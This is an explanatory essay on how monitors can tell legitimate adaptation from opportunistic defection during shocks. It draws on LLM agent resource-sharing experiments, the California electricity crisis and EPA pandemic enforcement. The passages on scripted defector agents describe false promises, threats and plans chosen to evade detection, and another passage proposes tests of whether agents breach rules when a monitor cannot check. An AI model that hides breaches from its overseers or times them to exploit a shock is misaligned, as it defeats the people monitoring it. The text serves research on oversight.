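Not knowing which option was better does not fully explain this. When asked separately under the original prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy earned more on average and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept paying the same amount. A very cautious player might give those answers and still pay at 10% risk, because a catastrophe would leave it with nothing, but caution cannot explain paying when there is no risk.

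Qwen3-235B came closest to a timed breach, typically contributing 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. A group of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when the others had already covered the target. It was apparently following the round number, much as Galanis's traders did when they became more open in certain rounds, although the pattern resembles the last-round defection expected of a selfish player.

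These results matter because a monitor that expects agents to adapt to a shock as a sensible person would may dismiss alarms that it should investigate. Rigid agents give a defector much less cover. In the opening example, 40% of honest agents behaved unusually during a heatwave, so an alarm had only a 4% chance of being correct. If only 10% of them did so, the chance would be about 16%, and if they behaved just as they do in calm conditions, it would return to 65%.

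Rigidity causes a different problem for a monitor that infers the state from what agents do. If six players contribute 2 units a round whatever the risk, their contributions reveal nothing about it, so the monitor could miss the shock.

A safer baseline would be the agents' behaviour in a simulated shock. The monitor would have to repeat the simulation whenever an operator changed the prompt, since a few new sentences made GPT-5.6 Luna respond to risk. Huynh and colleagues set the risk before each game and kept it fixed throughout, so a model that contributes the same amount in a safe game and a dangerous one might still react if a safe game suddenly became dangerous.

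### Draining a reserve they will need

Other experiments varied how fast the resource renewed itself. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents each managed a household that generated spare electricity by day and needed 10 kilowatt-hours at night. After using its spare power, each household was short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 for the group. Each household could cover the gap by drawing on a shared reserve, using less, or falling back on the public grid. The reserve regained energy fastest when it was half full.

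Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents with a shared reserve ten times each at four rates of renewal. They told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. They warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but did not ask the agents to protect it. The agents could see how full the reserve was and how much it would regain, but could not communicate or see one another's choices.

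All three models kept the reserve at or very near its most productive level when it could regain at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but drew it down when it could regain at most 10. At the slowest rate, 9.17, the agents effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. To make up the difference between 11 and 9.17, each household needed to save only less than half a kilowatt-hour a night.

To check that the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a single planner would have done for all four households with the same options, and found that it would have preserved the reserve in every condition. They also found that four selfish households would have preserved it if they valued service in the next round at about 94% or more of service in the present one. At 90%, the households would have drained it roughly as the models did.

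Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the result. A patient selfish agent would have held back, because it would soon need the reserve itself. When the reserve renewed most slowly, the households had to draw more than 93% of their grid power in the second half of the run. The models may have been impatient, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern. Longer reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but made no significant difference for the other two models.

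The households also had no agreement to break. Every agent saw the same reserve level, so none of them could use private knowledge of it as cover.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared a harsh environment, where fish multiplied slowly, with a rich one, where they multiplied three times as fast. The agents had no formula linking their catch to later stocks and had to learn from results. Each began with a short principle, either altruistic (such as "Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

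In the harsh environment, groups of smaller models overfished at the start and collapsed early, whichever principle they began with. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' inability to adapt. If greed had been the cause, the altruistic principle should have helped, as it did with larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4. In the rich environment, some altruistic groups caught so little that agents starved, which agents looking for a chance to take more would be unlikely to do. The comparison between models is rough because each condition had only ten runs, and in the harsh environment only one pair differed significantly.

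In both studies, the rate of renewal stayed the same throughout a run, so the agents faced bad conditions but no sudden change. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) did disturb the shared resource, apples, during play, in nine scenarios of increasing severity. Human groups usually had apples left at the end, while groups of language models regularly used them all up within 250 time steps. Human groups also did well in a version four times as long, with slower regrowth. The models ran out so regularly that the disturbances may have contributed little.

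### Agents told to defect

Kulshreshtha and colleagues wanted to know how much damage a deliberate defector could do, so they put one in a GovSim group of four. They scripted six kinds of behaviour:

- taking more than a fair share
- making false promises
- threatening the others
- punishing rule-breakers, even at a loss
- moving first to leave the others little choice
- panic buying, which means over-using early for fear that others will

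Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote several 12-round plans for each behaviour. It discarded those that did not fit and chose the best of the rest, judging them partly by how hard their messages would be to detect. It then revised the chosen plan after every round.

With one defector, GPT-5-mini groups lasted 6 rounds on average and GPT-4.1-mini groups 5.2, instead of the full 12. Groups failed fastest when the defector was openly greedy or moved first, and lasted longer when it made false promises. A punishing defector did the least harm, because it began punishing only after another agent had overfished. The results are less informative about weak models, because Mistral-7B groups collapsed after about one round even without a defector.

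Panic buying looks most like a breach timed to a shock. Its plans can specify a stock level at which over-use begins, so an observer would see an agent cooperate until conditions worsen and then defect. But the agent is following a plan that sets the timing, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would choose that moment for itself. It does show that one badly timed defector can ruin a group that would otherwise survive.

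### Incompetence, instruction or strategy

When an agent overuses a resource in bad times without needing the extra, there are three likely explanations. It may be incompetent and misjudge what the new conditions allow. It may be following an instruction, such as a prompt to take as much as possible. Or it may be acting strategically, taking more because it expects the conditions to hide the breach.

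Incompetence best explains the failures of the early GovSim models and of the small models in the harsh environment, which failed even when they started with altruistic principles. Kulshreshtha and colleagues' defectors were following instructions. Both causes probably contributed in the energy study, because its prompt told every agent to look after its own supply and the agents did that badly.

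An agent can also devise its own strategy for carrying out an instruction. Suppose a farmer tells an agent only to grow the largest possible crop, and the agent works out for itself that a heatwave is the safest time to exceed the limit. This case deserves more attention than an agent scripted to defect, because an inspector who read the prompt would find nothing about heatwaves in it.

The results of these studies can be explained without assuming that agents acted strategically. This is only weak evidence that agents would not exploit a shock, because the games gave them little reason to wait for one. In most of the games, everyone could see the stock, and no monitor had to decide whether an agent had a good excuse. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, agents with equal power kept a shared pool near capacity, while groups with unequal power exhausted it earlier and more often. Unequal power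 could explain this difference, so the result is not evidence that any agent was waiting for a shock.

A better test would vary whether the agent knows the state and, as in the reservoir comparison suggested earlier, whether it believes the monitor knows it. Suppose a heatwave arrives but one farm's soil is still wet, so taking 150 cubic metres instead of 100 would be a breach. The farm's agent receives its soil reading in half of the runs and not in the other half. In half of each group, the researchers tell the agent that the monitor receives the reading, and in the rest they tell it that the monitor does not. The table shows how often the agent would take 150 cubic metres if each explanation were correct.

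| Why the agent takes 150 | Knows soil is wet, thinks monitor knows | Knows soil is wet, thinks monitor doesn't | Has no reading, thinks monitor does | Has no reading, thinks monitor has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the reading | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often |
| It cannot make use of the reading | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Its prompt tells it to | Often | Often | Often | Often |
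| It expects to get away with it | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Often |

The first two columns are the clearest evidence of strategy, because in both the agent knows it has no excuse. An agent that cannot use the reading behaves just like one whose prompt tells it to take 150, so the researchers would have to repeat the runs without that instruction.

Even a clear difference between those two columns would show only that the agent exploits a monitor that lacks the reading. To test whether it waits for a shock, the researchers would also need to run the experiment in an ordinary week, when a draw of 150 would stand out. The extra water should be worth the same to the farm in both weeks. Otherwise the heatwave would increase the temptation as well as the cover, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

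The experiment would need more runs than these studies used. Huynh and colleagues mostly used ten per condition, as did Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. If breaches rose from 10% of runs to 30%, researchers would need about 60 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Adding more farms to each run would not make up for having too few runs, because agents that share a reservoir affect one another and so are not independent observations.

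The researchers could also ask the agent, in separate questions, whether it believes the monitor has the reading. The answers would show whether the agent understood its situation, but not how it would act. Three of Huynh and colleagues' models could identify the choice with the higher payoff but did not act on that knowledge, so an agent might know that nobody can check its soil and still keep to 100.

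## Power plants in California's electricity crisis, 2000–2001

The companies that sold electricity in California in 2000 had a great deal to gain by waiting for a shock, unlike the AI agents in the resource games, which had little. Hot weather, a dry year in the Northwest and expensive gas made high prices look natural. Old power plants also break down when they run hard, and only the people who ran a plant knew whether it was really unable to produce. Economists later reconstructed most of the other conditions hour by hour, so it is possible to estimate how much of the price rise those conditions explain.

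### The market and the shock

California opened its wholesale electricity market in April 1998. The state's utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies (AES, Duke, Dynegy, Mirant and Reliant) and bought most of their power in daily and hourly auctions. Every seller in an auction received the same price, set by the highest offer needed to meet demand. Most customers paid the utilities a fixed price, so high wholesale prices did almost nothing to reduce demand.

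The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let sellers charge market prices if they could show that they had no *market power*, the ability to push the price above the competitive level. Joskow and Kahn (2002) point out in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* that the grid operator's rules set no penalty for having a plant out of service. A company that idled a working plant therefore undermined its grounds for charging market prices, but it was less clear that it had broken a rule.

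In June 2000 the average price was about five times as high as a year earlier, and by December it was nearly 13 times as high. In January 2001 the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts, the main power exchange stopped trading and the state began buying power for the utilities. The largest utility, Pacific Gas & Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April. Prices stayed high until about mid-June.

Market conditions did change between 1999 and 2000. The price of natural gas rose from about $2.50 per thousand cubic feet in 1999 to $6 in late summer 2000. Plants around Los Angeles also needed permits for the nitrogen oxides they emitted, and the permit price rose from $1 or $2 a pound to about $35. California imported less than half as much power in August 2000 as in August 1999. Total demand in late summer was only 6% higher than in 1999, but the state's own gas-fired plants had to supply about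 76% more.

The same conditions made it profitable for a company to idle a working plant, without the cooperation from rivals that a cartel needs. In an example from Joskow and Kahn, a company owns 3,000 megawatts of plants, and the competitive price is $60 per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the plants cost to run. When demand is high, idling half of them raises the price by $36. The company gives up about $11,000 an hour on the idle half and earns $54,000 more on the rest. When demand is lower, idling half raises the price by only $3, and the company loses $3,000 an hour.

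### The price a competitive market would have charged

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what power would have cost each hour from June 1998 to October 2000 if no company had tried to influence the price. They started with the power the system needed and subtracted the output of nuclear, hydroelectric and other sources that did not set the price. They also subtracted imports, after reducing them slightly because a lower price would have attracted less power from other states. The remainder was the demand that California's gas-fired plants had to meet.

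They then ranked those plants by running cost, including fuel and pollution permits. In a competitive market, a plant runs whenever the price covers that cost, so the price roughly equals the running cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand.

The difficult step was deciding which plants to treat as broken. If Borenstein and colleagues had accepted the outages the companies reported, any false ones would have raised the benchmark and hidden the withholding. Instead, they simulated random breakdowns at rates taken from national records for the mid-1990s, repeated the simulation 100 times for each hour and averaged the results. When the working plants in a simulation could not meet demand, the researchers set the price at the legal maximum, so genuine shortages raised the benchmark.

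| Month | Average price paid ($ per megawatt-hour) | Competitive benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 32 | 31 |
| February 2000 | 30 | 30 |
| April 2000 | 27 | 32 |
| June 2000 | 120 | 54 |
| August 2000 | 166 | 76 |
| October 2000 | 102 | 68 |

From December to April, when demand was low, the gap averaged less than 2% of spending in both winters, too little to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the benchmark included the ordinary costs of running a plant, since prices should otherwise have exceeded it in winter too.

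Spending on wholesale power from June to October rose from $2.04 billion in 1999 to $8.98 billion in 2000. Borenstein and colleagues divided this spending into three parts. Production costs are what generating the power efficiently would have cost. Competitive rents are the profits that cheaper plants earn even in a competitive market. For example, if the last plant needed costs $70 to run, a plant that costs $30 also receives $70. The third part is what buyers paid above the competitive price.

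| Part of spending | Summer 1999 ($ million) | Summer 2000 ($ million) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
| Competitive rents | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Market power | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |

The shock therefore accounts for about 41% of the increase. The remaining 59% is in one respect an upper limit on the share caused by deliberate conduct, because it also includes the effects of confusion, bad judgement and faulty market rules. Borenstein and colleagues doubt that faulty rules alone explain much of it, since most of those rules would have done no harm if sellers had not exploited them.

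They also found that the companies' conduct had not changed much. At a given level of demand on the gas-fired plants, prices exceeded costs by about the same percentage in 2000 as in the two previous summers. The shock produced many more hours of high demand on those plants, and higher costs meant that the same percentage came to more dollars. A monitor that used the companies' past behaviour as its baseline, adjusted for demand, would have missed the problem because the baseline already included similar markups.

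### Plants that stood idle

Joskow and Kahn looked at how much each company produced, because a high price alone is not evidence of who raised it. (Southern California Edison, one of the utilities buying the power, commissioned their research.) They selected hours when the price was high enough for almost every gas-fired plant to make money, and left out hours when crowded transmission lines could have prevented plants in the south from sending power north. That left 96 hours in June 2000.

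| Company, southern California | Capacity (megawatts) | Average output | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 3,967 | 2,735 | 69% |
| Duke | 717 | 675 | 94% |
| Dynegy | 2,834 | 1,492 | 53% |
| Reliant | 3,790 | 2,492 | 66% |

Some capacity was legitimately idle because the grid operator pays plants to stand by in case another fails. Joskow and Kahn assumed that these companies supplied all 1,326 megawatts of unused reserves in southern California, although dams and out-of-state plants probably supplied some. Even so, reserves did not explain nearly 2,600 megawatts of idle capacity, or about 23% of the companies' capacity. Historically, plants of this kind had been out of service because of breakdowns about 7.5% of the time. In northern California, reserves could account for the whole gap, so Joskow and Kahn drew no conclusion there.

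The southern figure depends heavily on which idle units could have run. Joskow and Kahn repeated the comparison under stricter definitions. The table shows each of their results minus the unused reserves.

| Units treated as able to run | Unexplained megawatts, June | Unexplained megawatts, August |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 2,587 | 1,611 |
| Units that ran that day or the day before | 1,480 | 574 |
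| Units that ran at some point that day | 1,188 | 351 |
| Units running in that hour | 444 | None |

The first row counts every breakdown as suspicious. The last row is too generous, because a company could escape notice by switching a unit off completely. Output figures alone cannot show which row is closest to the truth. But June looks worse than August in every row, even though genuine breakdowns should have been rarer in June, when most units had recently returned from spring maintenance.

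Duke's record is the best evidence that incentives mattered. Duke had apparently sold about 90% of its potential output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher price in the daily auctions. Its plants across the state ran at 97% of capacity in the June hours. They faced the same weather and gas market as other companies' plants. But Duke was only one company, and its plants may have been in better condition.

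### The case for innocent explanations

Hogan and Harvey (2001), in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding*, offered innocent explanations for the gaps. Joskow and Kahn answered them in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (2001). The two pairs disagreed about whether the benchmark left out constraints that real plants face.

One such constraint is that a large steam unit takes hours to start. Its owner has to decide whether to start it before knowing the price, so a unit may sit idle in a profitable hour because of a poor forecast. Hogan and Harvey gave the example of Alamitos 2, a unit that ran at a loss on 17 June 2000. Joskow and Kahn replied that this was the only such loss among 660 cases in their June sample. If prices had been that hard to predict, owners should also have started many units that then lost money. Instead, almost all their errors raised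 prices. Borenstein and colleagues estimated that starting plants cost about $39 million over their whole study period, less than 1% of the payments they attributed to market power.

Later work supports part of Hogan and Harvey's criticism. In *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Mansur studied a market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. He found that the usual benchmark method exaggerates the waste caused by market power because it ignores limits on how plants can operate. Borenstein and colleagues estimated that this waste made up about $350 million of the $4.4 billion in California in the summer of 2000, so correcting the estimate would leave most of the total. The same limits could also have raised the competitive price in some hours, and the Pennsylvania result doesn't rule that out.

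Hogan and Harvey had a stronger argument about plants with annual emissions limits. An owner who expects higher prices in September has reason to save some of the plant's allowance in July. That would be legitimate adaptation, although the reduced output looks like withholding. Joskow and Kahn accepted this point and concentrated on June, when owners could not have known that prices would stay so high. Their evidence for later months is therefore weaker.

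Hogan and Harvey also questioned whether advance sales explained Duke's good record, because AES had sold even more in advance yet had unusually high outage rates. Joskow and Kahn answered that AES had in effect rented its plants to another company, Williams. Williams decided how much they produced and could profit when prices rose. A monitor judging whether a party has a reason to withhold therefore needs to know who controls a plant's output as well as who owns the plant.

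An article from the Cato Institute objects to the benchmark itself. It argues that if prices never rose above the running costs of the most expensive plant, nobody would build that plant, because it could not recover its construction costs. This is a good reason not to treat every price above the benchmark as an abuse. But the benchmark allowed prices to reach the legal maximum when capacity ran out, and the need to recover construction costs cannot explain why three companies' plants sat idle in profitable hours.

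The objections do not remove the price gap. Joskow and Kahn revised their estimates to address several of them, and the gap grew in every month from May to September. It is still hard to blame an individual company, because any single outage could have been genuine. Joskow and Kahn concede that all the outages may have been forced, but think the gap is large enough that the companies should have to show that they were.

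The benchmark may also understate how much the companies' own conduct raised prices, because it treats permit prices as an outside condition. Kolstad and Wolak (2003) found evidence consistent with sellers having used the permit market to help raise electricity prices. Joskow and Kahn suggest that a company could do this by idling an efficient plant. Dirtier plants then have to run, which increases demand for permits and appears to justify a higher electricity price.

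### Inspections and recordings

In a February 2001 report on plant outages, FERC's staff found no evidence that the companies they audited had taken plants out of service to influence prices. Joskow and Kahn called the report neither comprehensive nor definitive, and Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded that the work had not been thorough enough to support its finding.

A more careful inspection might not have settled the matter either. Joskow and Kahn learned from plant operators that declaring a breakdown is partly a matter of judgement. Many plants run for weeks with minor faults that make them less efficient or wear them out faster, and the owner decides when to shut down for repairs. An inspector could confirm that a pipe leaks without knowing whether the owner would have kept the plant running if a shutdown had not raised the price.

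Investigators learned more from records of conversations. Williams settled with FERC in 2001 over alleged withholding in April and May 2000. In January 2003, after FERC obtained transcripts of conversations among Reliant's staff, the company agreed to pay $13.8 million for withholding power on two days in June 2000. Joskow and Kahn had found that an average of almost 1,300 megawatts sat idle at Reliant's southern plants that month, although two days of withholding cannot account for a month's average.

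The California Public Utilities Commission concluded in September 2002 that the five large companies had left usable capacity idle on days when the state had blackouts. The companies disputed this. In March 2003, FERC's staff found that sellers had raised prices by making inflated offers, but they also blamed short supply and a badly designed market. They also reported that traders had given false gas prices to trade publications. Economists had used published gas prices, among other evidence, to calculate the benchmarks.

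The clearest evidence of a false outage came from Enron, a company that traded power. In a recorded phone call in January 2001, while California was having blackouts, an Enron trader asked the operator of a small plant in Las Vegas to think of a reason to shut down. The operator agreed and suggested calling it maintenance. An inspector who visited the next day might well have found people doing maintenance. The recording became public only in 2005. It shows how easily a company could make such a request during the crisis, but one call about a small plant is little evidence of how common these requests were.

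### A duty to offer power

In April 2001 FERC ordered generators in California to offer the grid operator any capacity that was able to run and not already committed. This *must-offer* rule took effect at the end of May, and in June FERC extended it to other western states. FERC also gave the grid operator control over the timing of planned maintenance and required companies to report unplanned outages. Companies that had been able to leave a plant idle without explanation now had to claim an outage or give another recognised excuse, so the monitor had a specific claim to check.

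The rule alone would have achieved little, because a company could comply by offering power at a price nobody would pay. FERC therefore also limited offers from gas-fired plants to a price based on their costs, at first only during shortages. Bohn, Broehm and colleagues (2002) describe a broader measure, in which FERC banned companies from exercising market power as a condition of selling at market prices. The ban covered both *physical withholding* (not offering power) and *economic withholding* (offering it at an inflated price). In 2002 California gave its own utilities commission the power to set maintenance standards and inspect plants.

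Prices fell at about the time these rules took effect, but gas also became cheaper, customers cut their use, and the state had signed long-term contracts that reduced sellers' gain from a high daily price. The fall in prices therefore cannot show how well the must-offer rule worked. The rule made false outages more important to a company that still wanted to withhold power, so it depended on someone checking the outage reports.

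### From an unexplained gap to an inquiry

The Californian studies suggest a method for the reservoir's monitor. The monitor would first establish the actual conditions from evidence the farms' agents could not alter, such as weather records and its own soil sensors. It would then calculate how much water honest agents would have used in those conditions and compare that total with the meter readings. Like Borenstein and colleagues, it should not accept an agent's own account of broken pumps or dying crops in this calculation. It should check afterwards whether those accounts explain the difference.

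The remainder can help the monitor decide where to look, but not whom to punish. Suppose that 7.5% of southern California's gas-fired capacity, the historical rate, was really broken in June 2000. That is about 850 megawatts, so even with a remainder this large, real breakdowns would account for about a third of the idle capacity that reserves could not explain.

An inquiry would therefore need evidence of how each decision was made. For a farm's agent, this could include its operator's instructions, the readings it received and its messages to other agents, if the monitor had required the farm, before the heatwave began, to keep these records. The Enron call might have mattered more if investigators had heard it the week it was made.

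## Pollution enforcement in the United States during the 2020 pandemic

In March 2020, with the pandemic keeping staff at home across the country, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would generally not penalise firms that missed pollution tests and reports because of it. FERC, by contrast, had responded to California's crisis by demanding more information from power companies. Whether a monitor should tighten or relax during a shock depends on the task, because reacting to suspicious behaviour and inspecting for breaches call for opposite changes.

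### What the EPA stopped penalising

On 26 March, the EPA's head of enforcement, Susan Bodine (2020), set out the policy in *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* and backdated it to 13 March. It covered routine duties such as testing smokestacks, checking equipment for leaks, sampling waste water, training staff and filing reports. The EPA did not expect to seek a penalty for a missed duty if it agreed that the pandemic was the cause.

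The firm had to record what it had failed to do and when, how the pandemic had caused the failure, and what it had done to comply as soon as possible. If it could not report the failure in the usual way, it could keep the record in its own files until the EPA asked for it. It generally did not have to make up missed tests that were due more often than every three months.

The limits on pollution stayed in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* summary notes that the policy did not broadly waive them. A plant whose pollution controls failed had to tell its regulator as quickly as possible, and the EPA would consider the pandemic when deciding how to respond. The policy offered no leniency for crimes or accidental spills. The EPA also expected drinking water suppliers to continue their normal sampling.

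Bodine explained that workers might be ill or unable to travel and that laboratories might be slow. The EPA's *Frequent Questions About the Temporary COVID-19 Enforcement Policy* adds that the agency had received many questions and wanted its staff to focus on serious threats rather than rule on each missed test in advance. In May the EPA clarified that a firm did not qualify if it skipped a test to save money when it had people available to do the work. The policy ended on 31 August 2020. Infections were rising again in some states, but the EPA expected firms to have learned by then how to operate despite the restrictions.

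The policy was meant to protect legitimate adaptation. The records it required were a step towards state verification, but they relied largely on the firm's own account. The policy's weakness was that it excused firms for skipping the tests that regulators use to learn about pollution. If a plant skips a smokestack test, nobody can later measure what came out of the stack that day.

Few firms openly claimed the exemption. For waste water, the EPA created a code that marked data as missing because of the pandemic, so that regulators could follow up later. According to The Hill's *350 facilities skip reporting water pollution under temporary EPA rule*, 352 facilities used the code, while Bodine put the figure at about 300 out of more than 49,600, or 0.6%. The Hill's *Dozens of facilities skipping out on EPA pollution monitoring have prior offenses* found that 55 of the 352, or about 16%, had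 faced formal enforcement before. That share means little without the same figure for all permit holders.

The policy may have had more effect than the low number of claims suggests, because a firm with something to hide would rather not draw attention to itself. *More Permission to Pollute*, an analysis of EPA data by EDGI, a group that tracks environmental enforcement, found that a significant proportion of facilities failed to report even though few claimed the exemption. EDGI adds that the failure to report continued a longer trend, so the pandemic cannot fully explain it.

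### Fewer visits to plants

State and local agencies carry out about 98.5% of the checks on air polluters. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021) gives the fullest count of their work during the pandemic. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2020, these agencies reported 63,225 checks of all kinds, only 2.1% fewer than the average for the previous four years.

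At major polluters, on-site checks fell by 25%, while off-site checks, such as reviews of test results and firms' own reports, rose by 4%. Based on these figures, on-site visits normally made up only about a fifth of the checks at major polluters, so the sharp fall in visits barely affected the total. The number of checks at these plants was 16% below average from April to June and 9% above average from July to September. Changes over the year ranged from an 88% fall in one state or territory to a 234% rise in another.

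The inspector general's staff counted checks but did not assess how thorough they were or measure pollution or compliance. They warned that off-site checks may be worse at finding violations, and that a large drop in checks could weaken deterrence. Inspections were already declining before the pandemic. Bloomberg Government's *Relaxed EPA Enforcement Threatens Mission, Agency Watchdog Says* reports that the EPA itself conducted 33% fewer inspections in fiscal 2018 than in fiscal 2007.

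### Whether pollution rose

Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, tried to measure the policy's effect on air quality. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of sites that release toxic chemicals, to separate 650 counties with at least six such sites from 1,456 counties with fewer. They used daily readings of fine particles, which can damage the lungs, from 24 February to 25 April 2020.

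Their method, *difference in differences*, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. They found that after the memo, pollution in the more industrial counties rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre relative to the others. The working paper puts this increase at 12% in some passages and 9% in another, and their published article, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), puts it at 11.8%.

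The main difficulty is that much else changed in the same weeks. Between March and May, 42 states and territories ordered people to stay at home. Persico and Johnson adjusted for these orders and for how far people travelled, using location data from phones. But the more industrial counties averaged 358,507 people and the others 47,437, and a lockdown may affect air quality differently in a city than over farmland.

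The pollution equation printed in the working paper also has no term for changes after 26 March that affected both groups, and none for the weather. A spell of still air across the country could therefore have looked like an effect of the policy. The paper's day-by-day model begins only two days before the memo, too late to show that the two groups had been following the same trend.

Dirty and clean areas can follow different pollution trends for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Sager and Singer (2023) studied an earlier set of air-quality rules and found that areas with dirtier air improved faster even where the rules did not apply, so difference in differences overstated the rules' effect. The same pattern in 2020 would make an increase in pollution in industrial counties harder to detect.

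Even if weaker enforcement did raise pollution, the memo may not have been the cause. Georgia's inspectors stopped visiting plants in mid-March, before the memo appeared, and resumed at the end of May. A plant manager there could have noticed that inspections had stopped without knowing about the memo. Readings from a county's air monitors also cannot distinguish a firm that switched off a filter to save money from one that could not get a broken filter repaired.

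EPA administrator Andrew Wheeler rejected the findings. He called the changes procedural and pointed to a 7% fall in air pollution since President Trump took office, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. That fall doesn't rebut the study, which compared counties over two months. His description of the policy was mostly accurate, but a procedural change can still weaken deterrence if the procedure is how violations are found.

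*Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, a study of Californian counties, adds little. It concludes that the oil industry may have polluted as much after the state's shutdown as before, possibly because of the policy, but that there was too little evidence to conclude the same about manufacturing. Pollution would probably also have stayed the same if the policy had no effect and refineries kept running.

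These studies make it plausible that air quality in industrial counties got worse relative to other counties, but the evidence that the policy caused this is weak. A better test would compare the emissions of plants in states that followed the EPA's approach with those of similar plants in states that kept their own penalties.

### When to act on an alarm

A monitor that sees something suspicious, such as a missed test, can make two kinds of mistake. It can act against an honest party, at a cost F, or fail to act against a defector, at a cost M. If p is the probability of defection given what the monitor has seen, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. The monitor should act if:

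pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F/(F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which the reservoir's monitor used. A shock lowers p, which fell from about 65% to about 4% in the opening example. In calm conditions, acting on the alarm is worthwhile if a miss does more than about half as much harm as a false alarm. In the heatwave, a miss would have to do about 22 times as much harm.

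The threshold also depends on what the monitor proposes to do. The table uses invented costs for three responses to a farm that draws too much water, and sets the cost of a miss at 50 for each.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Worth doing in calm conditions (p = 65%)? | Worth doing in a shock (p = 4%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the farm's records | 1 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off the extra water | 50 | 50% | Yes | No |
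| Expel the farm from the scheme | 200 | 80% | No | No |

The shock changes the decision only for the middle response, cutting off water on suspicion. A monitor should therefore stop doing this during a heatwave but keep asking for records, as long as asking imposes little burden and the records can reveal a breach.

By this reasoning, the EPA was right not to penalize firms for missing a test in April 2020, since so many honest firms were likely to miss one. It was also right to be stricter about spills and drinking water, where a miss could be disastrous. It is less clear whether the pandemic made ordinary air pollution more harmful, which would raise M and lower the threshold. Persico and Johnson thought so, because dirty air may worsen a respiratory disease, but their estimates varied widely between versions of their paper. In the first version, the extra pollution nearly doubled the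 daily death rate from COVID-19. An update put the increase at 19%, according to Canary Media, and the published article puts it at 10.6%.

### How often to inspect

Reacting less strongly to alarms weakens deterrence. The cartel in Green and Porter's model had to punish low prices even when they resulted from bad luck, because it could not find out the cause. A monitor that can inspect can avoid this by checking what happened and penalising only those who broke the rule.

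Suppose that an inspection always finds a breach. A selfish party keeps to the rule if the probability of inspection, q, multiplied by the penalty, P, is greater than the gain from breaking it, g:

qP > g

With a penalty of 100 and a gain of 10, the monitor has to inspect more than 10% of the time to deter a breach. If a shock raises the gain to 30, the monitor has to inspect more than 30% of the time. This condition does not depend on p, so the monitor has no reason to inspect less just because most unusual behaviour in a shock is innocent. Visits to major polluters fell by a quarter. The same cut would take a monitor that inspected 12% of the time down to 9%, which is too low to deter a breach worth 10 even if the shock had not raised the gain.

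In 2020, state and local agencies carried out nearly three times as many full off-site evaluations of major polluters as they had on average in earlier years. Less reliable inspections have to be more frequent. If an off-site evaluation finds only half of all breaches, deterring a breach with a gain of 30 requires an inspection rate of 60%.

It is uncertain whether the pandemic raised the gain from polluting. Firms short of cash had more reason to save on pollution controls, but many also produced less, so they had less to save. If the gain rises at some plants and falls at others, the monitor can move its inspectors instead of hiring more. Suppose ten inspections a month are just enough to deter 100 plants that would each gain 10. A shock raises the gain to 30 at 20 plants and halves it to 5 at the other 80. The first group needs six inspections and the second needs four, so ten are still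 enough. This works only if the monitor can tell which plants have more to gain, perhaps from their output and fuel costs.

A monitor that cannot inspect during the shock can promise to inspect afterwards, if evidence of a breach survives. The EPA's code for missing data made this possible for water reports. Inspectors could later establish whether a laboratory had really been closed, but not what a plant had released while nobody was testing.

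### The case for leniency

Firms that wanted to comply in the spring of 2020 faced obstacles, such as closed laboratories, that the threat of penalties would not have removed. The threat might have led some of them to send staff into crowded plants during an epidemic for tests that could wait. Inspectors faced the same risks, and the local agency for much of the Los Angeles area paused its visits to protect its staff, plant workers and the public. Announcing the policy also gave honest firms certainty, but it let dishonest firms know that a missed test would be easier to excuse.

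A laboratory experiment supports leniency when breaches can be accidental. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could give up 2 points so that the other player gained 3 to 8 points, depending on the version. In the main versions, each choice had a one in eight chance of being reversed by the computer. Players saw the resulting action but not whether their partner had intended it. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing.

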